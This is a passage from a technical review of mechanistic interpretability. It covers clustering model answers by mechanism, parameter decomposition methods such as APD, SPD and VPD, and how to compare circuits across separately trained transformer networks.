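H is larger when there are more clusters of similar size, so it penalises unnecessary clusters. The two spreads measure how much the answers within a cluster differ. A larger β favours more clusters, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to mechanism.

The same answers, processed in the same way, can form one cluster or two depending on β. Suppose splitting a set of answers into two equal halves reduces the total in brackets by 0.8 and raises H by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If β is 0.75, the benefit of splitting is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is less than the increase in H, so the answers stay in one cluster. If β is 1, the benefit is 0.8, which is more than the increase, so they split into two.

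For a question about who sang a particular song, Cho and colleagues found three clusters with β at 0.5, five at 0.75 and nine at 1.0. The three clusters at 0.5 differed mainly in style, such as whether the answer put the song title in bold or described the members of a band, and the singers named within each cluster varied widely. A researcher studying factual recall would probably have grouped the answers by singer, so it is useful that the method could group them differently. Many of the smaller clusters appeared to be subdivisions of the larger ones, because their most important features overlapped.

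To test whether the clusters reflect causes of the model's behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened the features most important to a typical answer in each cluster and measured how much the model's preference for that cluster's answers changed. The correlation between the intervention's strength and this change ranged from 0.20 to 0.39 across settings. It was close to zero for clusters based only on meaning, and between 0.10 and 0.23 when the features came from a random answer in the cluster instead of a typical one. The clusters therefore contain some information about mechanism, although most correlations were modest.

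They also report that their clusters had the lowest combined spread in 94% of comparisons with k-means. This is weaker evidence, because their method minimises nearly the same quantity and the k-means versions clustered by meaning alone or mechanism alone.

### What remains of the task description

Even without a task label, researchers have to decide which data to use, which output to score, what makes two cases similar, and how many groups to form.

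| Study | Data | Output scored | What makes cases similar | What sets the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Tokens the model predicts well | Error on the right token | Gradients | The researchers |
| Marks and colleagues | The same, without repeated pairs | Probability of the right token | Gradients, activations or effects | For most versions, a rule that favours clusters with several contexts |
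| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Texts that activate one feature | That feature's activation | Earlier features and heads | A density rule |
| Rai and colleagues | Prompts from up to four tasks | Right answer compared with wrong ones | Important edges | The gap statistic or the number of variants |
| Cho and colleagues | Sampled answers to one question | The words of each answer | Meaning and feature effects | β |

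Choosing a dataset can be much less arbitrary than choosing a task label, because a language model has a natural range of inputs, which is text like its training data. Marks and colleagues used text of this kind. Rai and colleagues used prompts that people had written for known tasks, so their results don't show that DCD-Cluster can find a useful group in ordinary text. Even ordinary text favours common behaviours, so a mechanism that the model uses once in a million tokens is unlikely to form a cluster in a sample of ten thousand.

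For the output, a reasonable default score is the error on the next token. Language models are trained to predict that token, so this score is less arbitrary than the difference between two names' logits. Its drawback is that predictions of the same token tend to be grouped together, as they were in the gradient clusters. Scoring the model's whole distribution over next words might reduce this problem.

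The number of groups is harder to justify. On the same mixture of tasks in Qwen, the gap statistic gave 7, 8, 12 or 13 clusters, depending on how Rai and colleagues reduced and clustered the data. There may be no right number when processing changes gradually, as it seems to with the position of a box in a list. Researchers can avoid choosing one number by reporting several levels of grouping, as Cho and colleagues do. If the small groups fit inside the larger ones, a disagreement over whether there are three or nine groups is only about how much detail to include.

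The similarity measure is the choice most like a task label, and it has no obvious default. It determines whether the Dallas and Miami prompts count as one mechanism or two, and likewise for IOI in two languages. But it is less arbitrary than a task label, because a task label lists which inputs belong together, while a similarity measure is a general rule applied to every input, and the network's activity determines where each one goes. The groups can therefore surprise the people who chose the rule, as the clusters of answers by style did. If two rules produce different groups, more clustering won't show which is right. A more direct test would be to swap intermediate activations between two inputs in the same group and see whether the network still computes the right answer, as Makou and colleagues did for common and rare tokens.

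## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Grouping inputs requires a rule for when a network has processed two of them in the same way. The rules described so far compare activations, gradients or edge scores. Another rule compares which parts of the weights the network uses, since the weights are the same for every input but the network probably doesn't depend on all of them each time. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into a sum of pieces so that the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. Two inputs then share a mechanism to the extent that they need the same pieces.

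### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations, x, into another, Wx. The simplest piece of a matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of two vectors, u and v. Its output is

u × (v · x)

so it measures how much of the direction v is present in x and adds that much of the direction u to the result.

Take the network from the first section that stores three features in two neurons, in directions 120 degrees apart. This matrix writes the features into the neurons:

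| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

It is better to split the matrix into three pieces, one for each column, than into two, one for each row, because feature 2 would then need both row pieces. If the pieces are columns, an input that contains only one feature needs only one piece. The other two multiply zeros, so removing them changes nothing. Standard ways of factorising a matrix would give at most two pieces here, because the matrix has only two rows. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than rows or columns, so it can separate features in superposition.

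### Toy networks with planted parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced this approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component has a value for every weight in the network, so it can span several layers. Training aims for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few used on each input and each one simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. For each input, APD estimates every component's effect from gradients, keeps the k strongest, and trains these to reproduce the network's output on their own.

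They tried APD on toy networks whose parts they thought they knew. One type of network squeezes 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10. APD's components had almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.996, but were 6% to 11% too short. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and a variant spreads those neurons over two layers. APD found components for the individual functions, though some also picked up part of a second function, especially in the two-layer network.

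APD is impractical for larger models because every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and because researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, which splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. Small added networks learn to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input without changing the output, so researchers don't have to choose k. SPD recovered the 5 and the 40 features, with lengths within about 1% of the correct values. It also worked on a three-layer network that computes 102 functions, while APD struggled at that depth.

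One test concerns feature splitting, in which larger sparse autoencoders tend to break broad features into narrow ones. They inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network with 5 features and 2 dimensions. A dictionary of activations could keep adding narrower latents at that point. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix and used two, the fewest that can add up to it. Many other pairs of directions would have worked equally well, so only the sum is meaningful.

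The result was less clear for the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, because the researchers did not know in advance how its output matrix should divide. APD had split the matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that are active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one large component. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But SPD also split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function when they set its penalty on active subcomponents too high. That setting made the reconstruction worse, which is a reason to reject it, but changing the setting still changed the number of components from 1 to about 100.

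In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. It found a single subcomponent in every query, key and value matrix except the last value matrix, which had 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

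### The four requirements of VPD

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose a complete, though small, language model. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, because they had already used the acronym APD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

where each product of a u and a v is one subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. A separate network gives every subcomponent a causal importance, g, at every token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

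m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7.

VPD has four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | How training enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The pieces add up to the original weights | Δ makes up any difference, and a penalty keeps Δ small |
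| Minimal | The model needs few subcomponents on any input | A penalty on the total importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | The output stays the same whichever unneeded subcomponents one removes | Two reconstruction losses, one with random values of r and one with the most harmful values |
| Simple | Each subcomponent does as little as possible | Rank one, and an extra penalty on frequent use |

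The loss adds up the five terms in the last column, each with its own weight:

β₁ × adversarial reconstruction + β₂ × random reconstruction + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × size of Δ

Both reconstruction losses use KL divergence to compare the masked model's output with the original model's. For the adversarial loss, a second optimiser, the adversary, adjusts r to maximise this divergence. The inputs are ordinary training text, and the comparison covers the full next-word distribution at every position. No part of the loss depends on a contrasting prompt or a preferred answer.

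### Removable in any combination

The third requirement matters most for telling parts apart. Suppose the logit for the right word is 2 on some input, where subcomponent A adds 3 to it and subcomponent B subtracts 3.

| Removed | Logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | 5 |

If a test removed every supposedly unneeded part at once, a researcher could dismiss both A and B. Under VPD they couldn't, because removing just one of them changes the output. They also couldn't keep A and dismiss B, since removing B would raise the logit to 5. Both therefore count as needed on this input. Most circuit searches test only the removal of everything outside the circuit at once, so they can miss pairs like this.

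The same requirement rules out decompositions that merely memorise the data. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 doubles its input. Given three training inputs, its weight could be split into a separate piece of 2 for each input, plus a leftover piece of −4 to keep the total at 2. Each input's piece would give exactly the right output on its own, so the decomposition would be a lookup table with three parts, even though the network has only one.

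The stricter test lets the unneeded pieces vary. On the first input, that input's own piece stays on while the other two and the leftover can each be on or off. The effective weight can then range from −2 to 6, and the output is usually wrong. A single piece with a weight of 2 passes, because every input needs it. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument for a network of any size. Without looking inside the network, one can build a component for each training example that reproduces the right output, and this decomposition fails only the stricter test.

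Passing the test also makes explanations of different inputs compatible. If one prompt needs one set of subcomponents and another prompt needs a different set, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this. The test therefore provides a way to tell parts apart without describing a task. Something counts as a separate part if, on every input that doesn't need it, removing it along with any other unneeded parts leaves the output unchanged.

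The criterion doesn't fully determine how many parts there are, however. Suppose two subcomponents do unrelated jobs but write to the same direction, u. Their sum also has rank one, since

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

If no input needs both jobs, merging them doesn't change the total importance. VPD separates them with the frequency penalty, which multiplies the number of positions that need a subcomponent by the base-2 logarithm of one more than that number. In a batch of 16 positions, one subcomponent that 8 positions need has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4. Two subcomponents that 4 positions each need have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6, so the penalty favors splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues added it after noticing subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated things. They acknowledge that they have no principled measure of simplicity, so whether a case like this counts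 as one part or two depends on a penalty they chose because it worked.

### What VPD found in a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 weight matrices. Of these, 9,972 ended up live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. A typical token position needed 205 of the live subcomponents, or about 2%.

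Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "or". Another is active mainly at the start of emoticons. When the researchers changed the direction it writes to, the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. This is decent evidence that the subcomponent has a distinct function, but the researchers picked the example because it suited the method, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

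To look for feature splitting, they ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across this eightfold increase in capacity. "Live" here means active at least once in a million tokens, which differs from the earlier definition, so these counts aren't comparable with the 9,972 above. In transcoders, the number of live features rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

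A steady count doesn't guarantee that the runs found the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues also checked how many subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest. Only 2.7% did, whereas 57% of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a large transcoder. They take this as further evidence against splitting, but VPD's subcomponents have few close matches across runs in general, which would also keep the percentage low.

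### Parts that cross attention heads

Most of the circuits in earlier sections use attention heads as nodes. VPD decomposes a layer's query matrix for all heads together, and does the same for its key matrix, so a subcomponent can belong to several heads. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent had some weight in more than one head. That alone is weak evidence that the subcomponents function across heads, because the weights in some heads might do nothing.

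The evidence is better for one pair of subcomponents. Like GPT-2 small, the decomposed model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, although other heads in the same layer do this to a lesser extent. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each needed at over 96% of positions, interact strongly in several heads when two tokens are close together. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query subcomponents had very little effect. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated this attention in every head that had shown it. In this model, the counterpart of the IOI circuit's "previous token head" might therefore be the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

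### Grouping subcomponents

Each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism with more than one dimension, or one that spans several matrices, needs several of them. VPD's training doesn't group them, so someone has to do that afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same positions, and choose the grouping with the lowest cost:

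cost = sum over groups of [times needed × (log₂ k + α × rank)]

Here k is the number of groups, and α sets how heavily the cost counts the size of each group. Merging shortens the list of groups but forces a reader to look at a larger group each time the model needs any part of it. For two equally common subcomponents, merging pays if

α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the chance that the model needs one of them at a position where it needs the other. With 10,000 groups, the limit for α is 6.6 if c is 50% and about 60 if c is 90%. An α of 10 therefore merges only the 90% pair, and an α of 5 merges both. The researchers did not tune α carefully, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them. Their method also considers only one token position at a time, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, as the parts of an induction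 head do.

### Repeating the decomposition with another seed

If the realist view is right, VPD should return much the same subcomponents when run with a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with several seeds and matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in another.

| What they compared across seeds | Average cosine similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written to (u) | 0.48 |
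| VPD, directions read from (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is strict because it multiplies the similarities of the two directions, so two similarities of 0.7 give only 0.49. But even for single directions, VPD is much less consistent than ordinary transcoders, and only slightly more consistent than transcoders also designed to reproduce the model's final output.

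Some inconsistency is harmless, because two runs could divide a two-dimensional mechanism along different directions, as with the identity matrix, and still agree on the sum. Grouping the subcomponents should remove that kind of disagreement, but the groups match across runs only a little better than the individual subcomponents do. Either the grouping is poor or the runs find different parts. The comparison covers only directions, so subcomponents from different runs could still have similar effects.

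Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they care more about mechanistic faithfulness than about consistency between seeds. That priority is reasonable for people who want to edit a model, but the inconsistency is a problem for a realist, because VPD has perhaps the strictest task-free criterion for a part and still hasn't produced a stable list of parts.

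### How hard the adversary should search

VPD only partly meets its own standard. After training, the researchers gave the adversary more steps in which to find harmful removals among the subcomponents that the model supposedly didn't need:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 40 means that the output has changed beyond recognition, so some combinations of "unneeded" subcomponents matter a great deal.

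Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, though. Suppose that, of 100 idle subcomponents, 50 each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel out. An adversary that removes only the 50 negative ones raises the logit by 5, even though none of the 100 is doing anything useful. To make such selective removal harder, the evaluation forces the adversary to use the same removals on all 128 text sequences in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals people will want to make, and on which inputs. If that is the right test, the line between needed and unneeded parts depends partly on people's purposes, which is close to what pragmatists about explanation have long held.

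The reconstruction is also incomplete. The original model's prediction error is 2.71, and keeping only the needed subcomponents raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. Random removals raise the error less, to 2.84.

Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. VPD can list the subcomponents that a prompt needs, but nobody has explained how this larger network selects them.

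### Doubts about circuits from learned masks

Even 205 subcomponents per position are too many to study by hand, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune further to explain a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importance values that preserve this prediction with as few subcomponents as possible. Unlike the decomposition itself, this step uses a task description, which consists of a chosen prompt, a chosen position and a right answer.

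They first used the learned values directly as masks, much as Edge Pruning does for edges. This left six subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb. But when the adversary could choose among the remaining subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents.

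The researchers conclude that the small graph leaves out most of the computation, including whatever holds back competing words. They think the same is probably true wherever masks are learned without an adversary, which they say covers much of the circuits literature. If they are right, the same doubt applies to the low-overlap sheaves in GPT-2, which Chen and colleagues tested with everything else set to zero.

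They tested this doubt on graphs from their own decomposition, not on other groups' published circuits. The comparison between 6 and 150 also exaggerates the adversary's effect, because the search that found 6 subcomponents used a size penalty about 11 times as strong as the search that found 150. Predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >" gives a fairer comparison, since the penalty was only twice as strong and the graphs had 14 and 158 subcomponents. The adversary probably accounts for most of that difference.

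Although the small circuit is incomplete, its six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess". The larger graph is also incomplete, since an adversary with only four steps lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. A stronger adversary would presumably require a larger graph, so the count of 150 parts depends on the adversary's strength.

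The larger graphs are still useful for comparing prompts. For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions, an overlap of 0.44. The subcomponents that respond to "lost" were in both graphs, while those that carry femaleness were in only one. Researchers can list which parts the two prompts share and which they don't, without having to decide whether the prompts use "the same mechanism".

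### Decomposing for chosen inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have gone back to choosing the inputs. In an early case, Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing those specific to either athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport.

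Christensen and Smith point out that two sentences use little of the model, so training on them can turn the idle subcomponents into a new, smaller circuit that GPT-2 doesn't contain. To prevent this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a new circuit couldn't depend on all its parts being present.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026, workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML) turns the choice of inputs into a general method. Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of a model that process the target data and leave the rest to one large catch-all component. They targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, and extracted a CSS-only model from a four-layer transformer with about 7% of the computation that the transformer's full decomposition had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and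 rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the circuits they recover as reproducible. Their method keeps VPD's four requirements, so it restores only the inputs from the task description and still has no contrasting prompts. Comparing the subcomponents from a CSS run with those needed for CSS text in a full decomposition would directly test whether the choice of inputs affects the boundaries of the parts. If they match, the choice only determined which parts to look for; if not, it also helped determine what the parts are.

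## Comparing circuits in separately trained networks

Researchers can measure how much two circuits found in the same network overlap, because both searches can return the same edge. They can't do this for separately trained networks, because training doesn't line up the parts of one network with the parts of another, even if the two share an architecture and a training set. Yet most researchers want their findings to cover more than one network, and a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) would be of little interest if only GPT-2 small had it.

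### Why a head's number is arbitrary

In a head's label, such as 10.7, the number after the point doesn't identify the corresponding head in another model. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with all their weights only reorders the sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, so the heads of a single layer can be numbered in 479,001,600 ways without changing what the model does.

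In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 pushes the model away from the right name in IOI. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues also studied five models with the same architecture that differ only in their seeds. In one of them, the head with the same label, 10.7, instead belongs to a pair of heads that carries the information for choosing the right name.

### Five criteria for a match

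Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of different models could correspond:

| Criterion | Two heads correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Function | do the same thing |
| Position | are in the same layer or at the same relative depth |
| Development | appear at the same point in training |
| Relations | interact with other parts in the same way |
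| Configuration | occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott measured the average share of attention that a head directs from each token to the one before it.

Strong attention to the previous token emerged at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest heads, though larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more sharply. The position of the strongest head was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

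The timing result is weaker than the 95% suggests, because any measure that starts low and rises during training will follow a similar curve in every model. Trott also measured only where heads attend and did not test whether the models' predictions depend on those heads.

Trott thinks performing the same function is probably the only criterion that two circuits must meet to count as the same, and that the other criteria add confidence. Applying this criterion requires someone to specify the function, which takes a task description or something close to it.

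Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads without first specifying what each head does. They trained small GPT-style models many times from different seeds, then compared each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another copy. A head's stability is its cosine similarity to its best match in each copy, averaged over the copies. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches across layers, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, so a head's layer helps locate its match in another copy, though its number within the layer doesn't.

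These scores have a high minimum, even for unrelated heads, because attention is never negative and the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself. On a one-token prompt, every head would score 1. This may partly explain why stability fell as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. But the minimum is the same for every layer, so it can't explain why the middle layers are the least stable.

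### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without working out what the algorithm is. They start from the idea that one algorithm has many possible implementations. If two models share an algorithm, other implementations of it should be no closer to one model than to the other. Their measure, called congruity, works as follows:

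1. Find components of model 1 that don't matter for the task and change some of them. This gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Record the activations of model 1, its variant and model 2 on the same inputs.
3. Score 1 if model 1 is at least as close to its variant as to model 2, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same for model 2 and a variant of model 2.
5. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and compute

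congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The distance between two models is the error left after fitting the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's, in whichever direction gives the larger error. Rotating a model's activations therefore doesn't change the distance.

Suppose n is 10. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 20 and congruity is 0. If each is closer to its own variant in half of the rounds, s is 10 and congruity is 1. But s would also be 10 if model 1 were always closer to its own variant and model 2 never were, which could happen if changing model 2's components shifts its activations a lot. Congruity would then be 1 even though the two models' comparisons gave opposite results in every round, so reporting the two directions separately would be safer.

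Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of that transformer, with two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, to preserve its computation.

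Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups. The 0.43 average seems to include comparisons of each algorithm with itself. If those scored about 1, different sorting algorithms would average only about 0.24. The results are good evidence that congruity can detect a shared algorithm across very different architectures. But the variants were trained to follow the same intermediate steps, which probably made their activations more alike than those of networks that learned the same algorithm independently.

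They then applied the test to IOI. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit and that Pythia models use a different one, which is consistent across sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. These results agree with the earlier studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so their activations might differ regardless of which IOI circuits they use. Testing models from one family with different IOI circuits would help separate these explanations.

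The test doesn't need a description of the algorithm, but it still needs a task. Sun and Toneva used 200 IOI sentences and made the variants by changing only heads outside the known IOI circuit. They point out that the test doesn't require a complete circuit, only individual components that don't matter. However, whether a component matters depends on the inputs and the score.

### Same at which level?

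The four sorting algorithms are the same if the description is "sort the list, then check it", but different if the description specifies the kind of check. Sun and Toneva prove that defining "the same algorithm" as a match at some level of description cannot distinguish between models that have the same outputs on a task, because each model can be described as a single step from input to output.

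Ruling out this trivial description doesn't solve the problem. A third model can run the first two side by side and average their outputs. The first two are then both correct partial descriptions of the third, however different they are. The problem also arises if each model has one variable that affects nothing. Since one real number can encode several others (0.1324 encodes 0.12 and 0.34 in alternating digits), a relabelling can store everything one model computes in the other's unused variable.

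A claim that two models share an algorithm therefore has to specify a level of abstraction, and the choice affects how much similar activations can establish. Leaving out some error terms, Sun and Toneva prove that

distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations

where κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. A vague description like "sorts somehow" allows very different implementations, so κ is large, and even identical activations guarantee little. A detailed description makes κ small but matches fewer models. In congruity, the changes that produce the variants set the level, and Sun and Toneva know of little research on how to choose those changes.

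### Equally accurate models with circuits of different sizes

In 30 recurrent networks that track whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, He and colleagues measure how many hidden units carry a particular piece of information, rather than whether the networks share an algorithm. To test a set of units, they replace its activations with those from a run on a string with a different beginning, then let the network continue. The test succeeds if the network's answer fits the other beginning. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more often than a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, these equally accurate networks have circuit sizes of two, three and four units.

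They did the same for IOI with attention heads, copying outputs from a prompt in which the other name repeats. Full accuracy on the task was at least 98.9% in all six models:

| Model | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
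| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the stricter threshold, models that differ only in their seeds have circuits of different sizes. But the success rates that determine these sizes are close, and at a threshold of 90% the circuits are the same size. One model's circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

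In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passes the 90% threshold. A network can therefore have many circuits for a task while a sufficiently specific question still has a single answer. All five pairs combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, so their depths are similar across the models.

### What a limited number of interventions can establish

"Two heads are enough at a threshold of 90%" is a claim about a success rate, so testing it is like testing whether a coin lands heads more than 90% of the time. A coin that does so 97.5% of the time soon gives itself away, but one at 90.5% takes a great many tosses. He and colleagues turn this into a general theory. They define the information distance, D*, as the average evidence per intervention that separates the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. A test that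 is sure to confirm the claim when it is true, and that confirms it wrongly with probability at most α, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. For one set of heads with success rate μ and a threshold τ,

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α at 5% and τ at 90%, seed 81 needs at least 69 interventions because its best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, while seed 343 needs about 21,000 because its best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time. In simulated audits that also had to find the right pair, the median number of interventions was 391 for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. Both models have a circuit size of two, so size alone does not show that one claim is far harder to establish. When the success rate is close to τ, halving the gap between them makes the number of interventions needed about four times as large.

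If D* is 0, no amount of data can distinguish two systems. He and colleagues built two systems of simple units, one recurrent and one a feed-forward chain, that produce the same outputs from the same inputs at the moment of response. No one can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Showing that a circuit is large enough also takes fewer interventions than showing that it is the smallest. One successful set of three heads establishes that three are enough, but researchers have to rule out every pair to establish that two are not. He and colleagues ran these checks only in instruction-tuned models with up to about three billion parameters, where each task took between about 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. They could determine the exact circuit size for six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling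 capital cities, it was two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

Researchers normally estimate success rates from a fixed batch of prompts and use those estimates to determine circuit size. With 100 prompts, this method confirmed false claims 38% of the time when they were off by half a percentage point. Some reported differences between models' circuits may therefore be sampling error. The stricter tests avoid this problem, but their results apply only to the chosen prompts, threshold and intervention. This fits the middle view that the network determines the answer once researchers have fully specified the question.

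### Different parts or a different algorithm?

A circuit of three heads may run the same algorithm as a circuit of two, with the same information spread across more heads. All three heads in GPT-2 small's circuit are S-inhibition heads, which make later heads attend less to the repeated name. The tests by He and colleagues don't show whether the pairs of heads in the seed models have the same function, so the difference in size is not yet evidence of a different algorithm.

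*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the IOI algorithm in Pythia models stayed the same during training while individual components changed, and that larger models needed more components. Barez and colleagues call this kind of agreement weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms. In strong universality, they also converge on the same internal representations.

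Two papers look for structure that separately trained networks share, and treat the choice of heads as incidental. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two training runs learn the same features up to a rotation of the activation space, which would explain why their directions differ until they are aligned. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) still starts with a task, and looks for small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for it. It reports that six language models share a one-dimensional subspace for subject-verb agreement and a pair of subspaces for IOI.

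The best-known claim that separately trained networks learn different algorithms comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which studies networks that add numbers the way a clock does, starting again from zero after a fixed total. The networks place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. A "clock" network adds the angles and gets 240 degrees, which is 8. A "pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at 120 degrees. For 10 + 10, which also makes 8 on a clock, the average is in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees. The averages of all pairs that add up to 8 lie on this line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line to get the answer.

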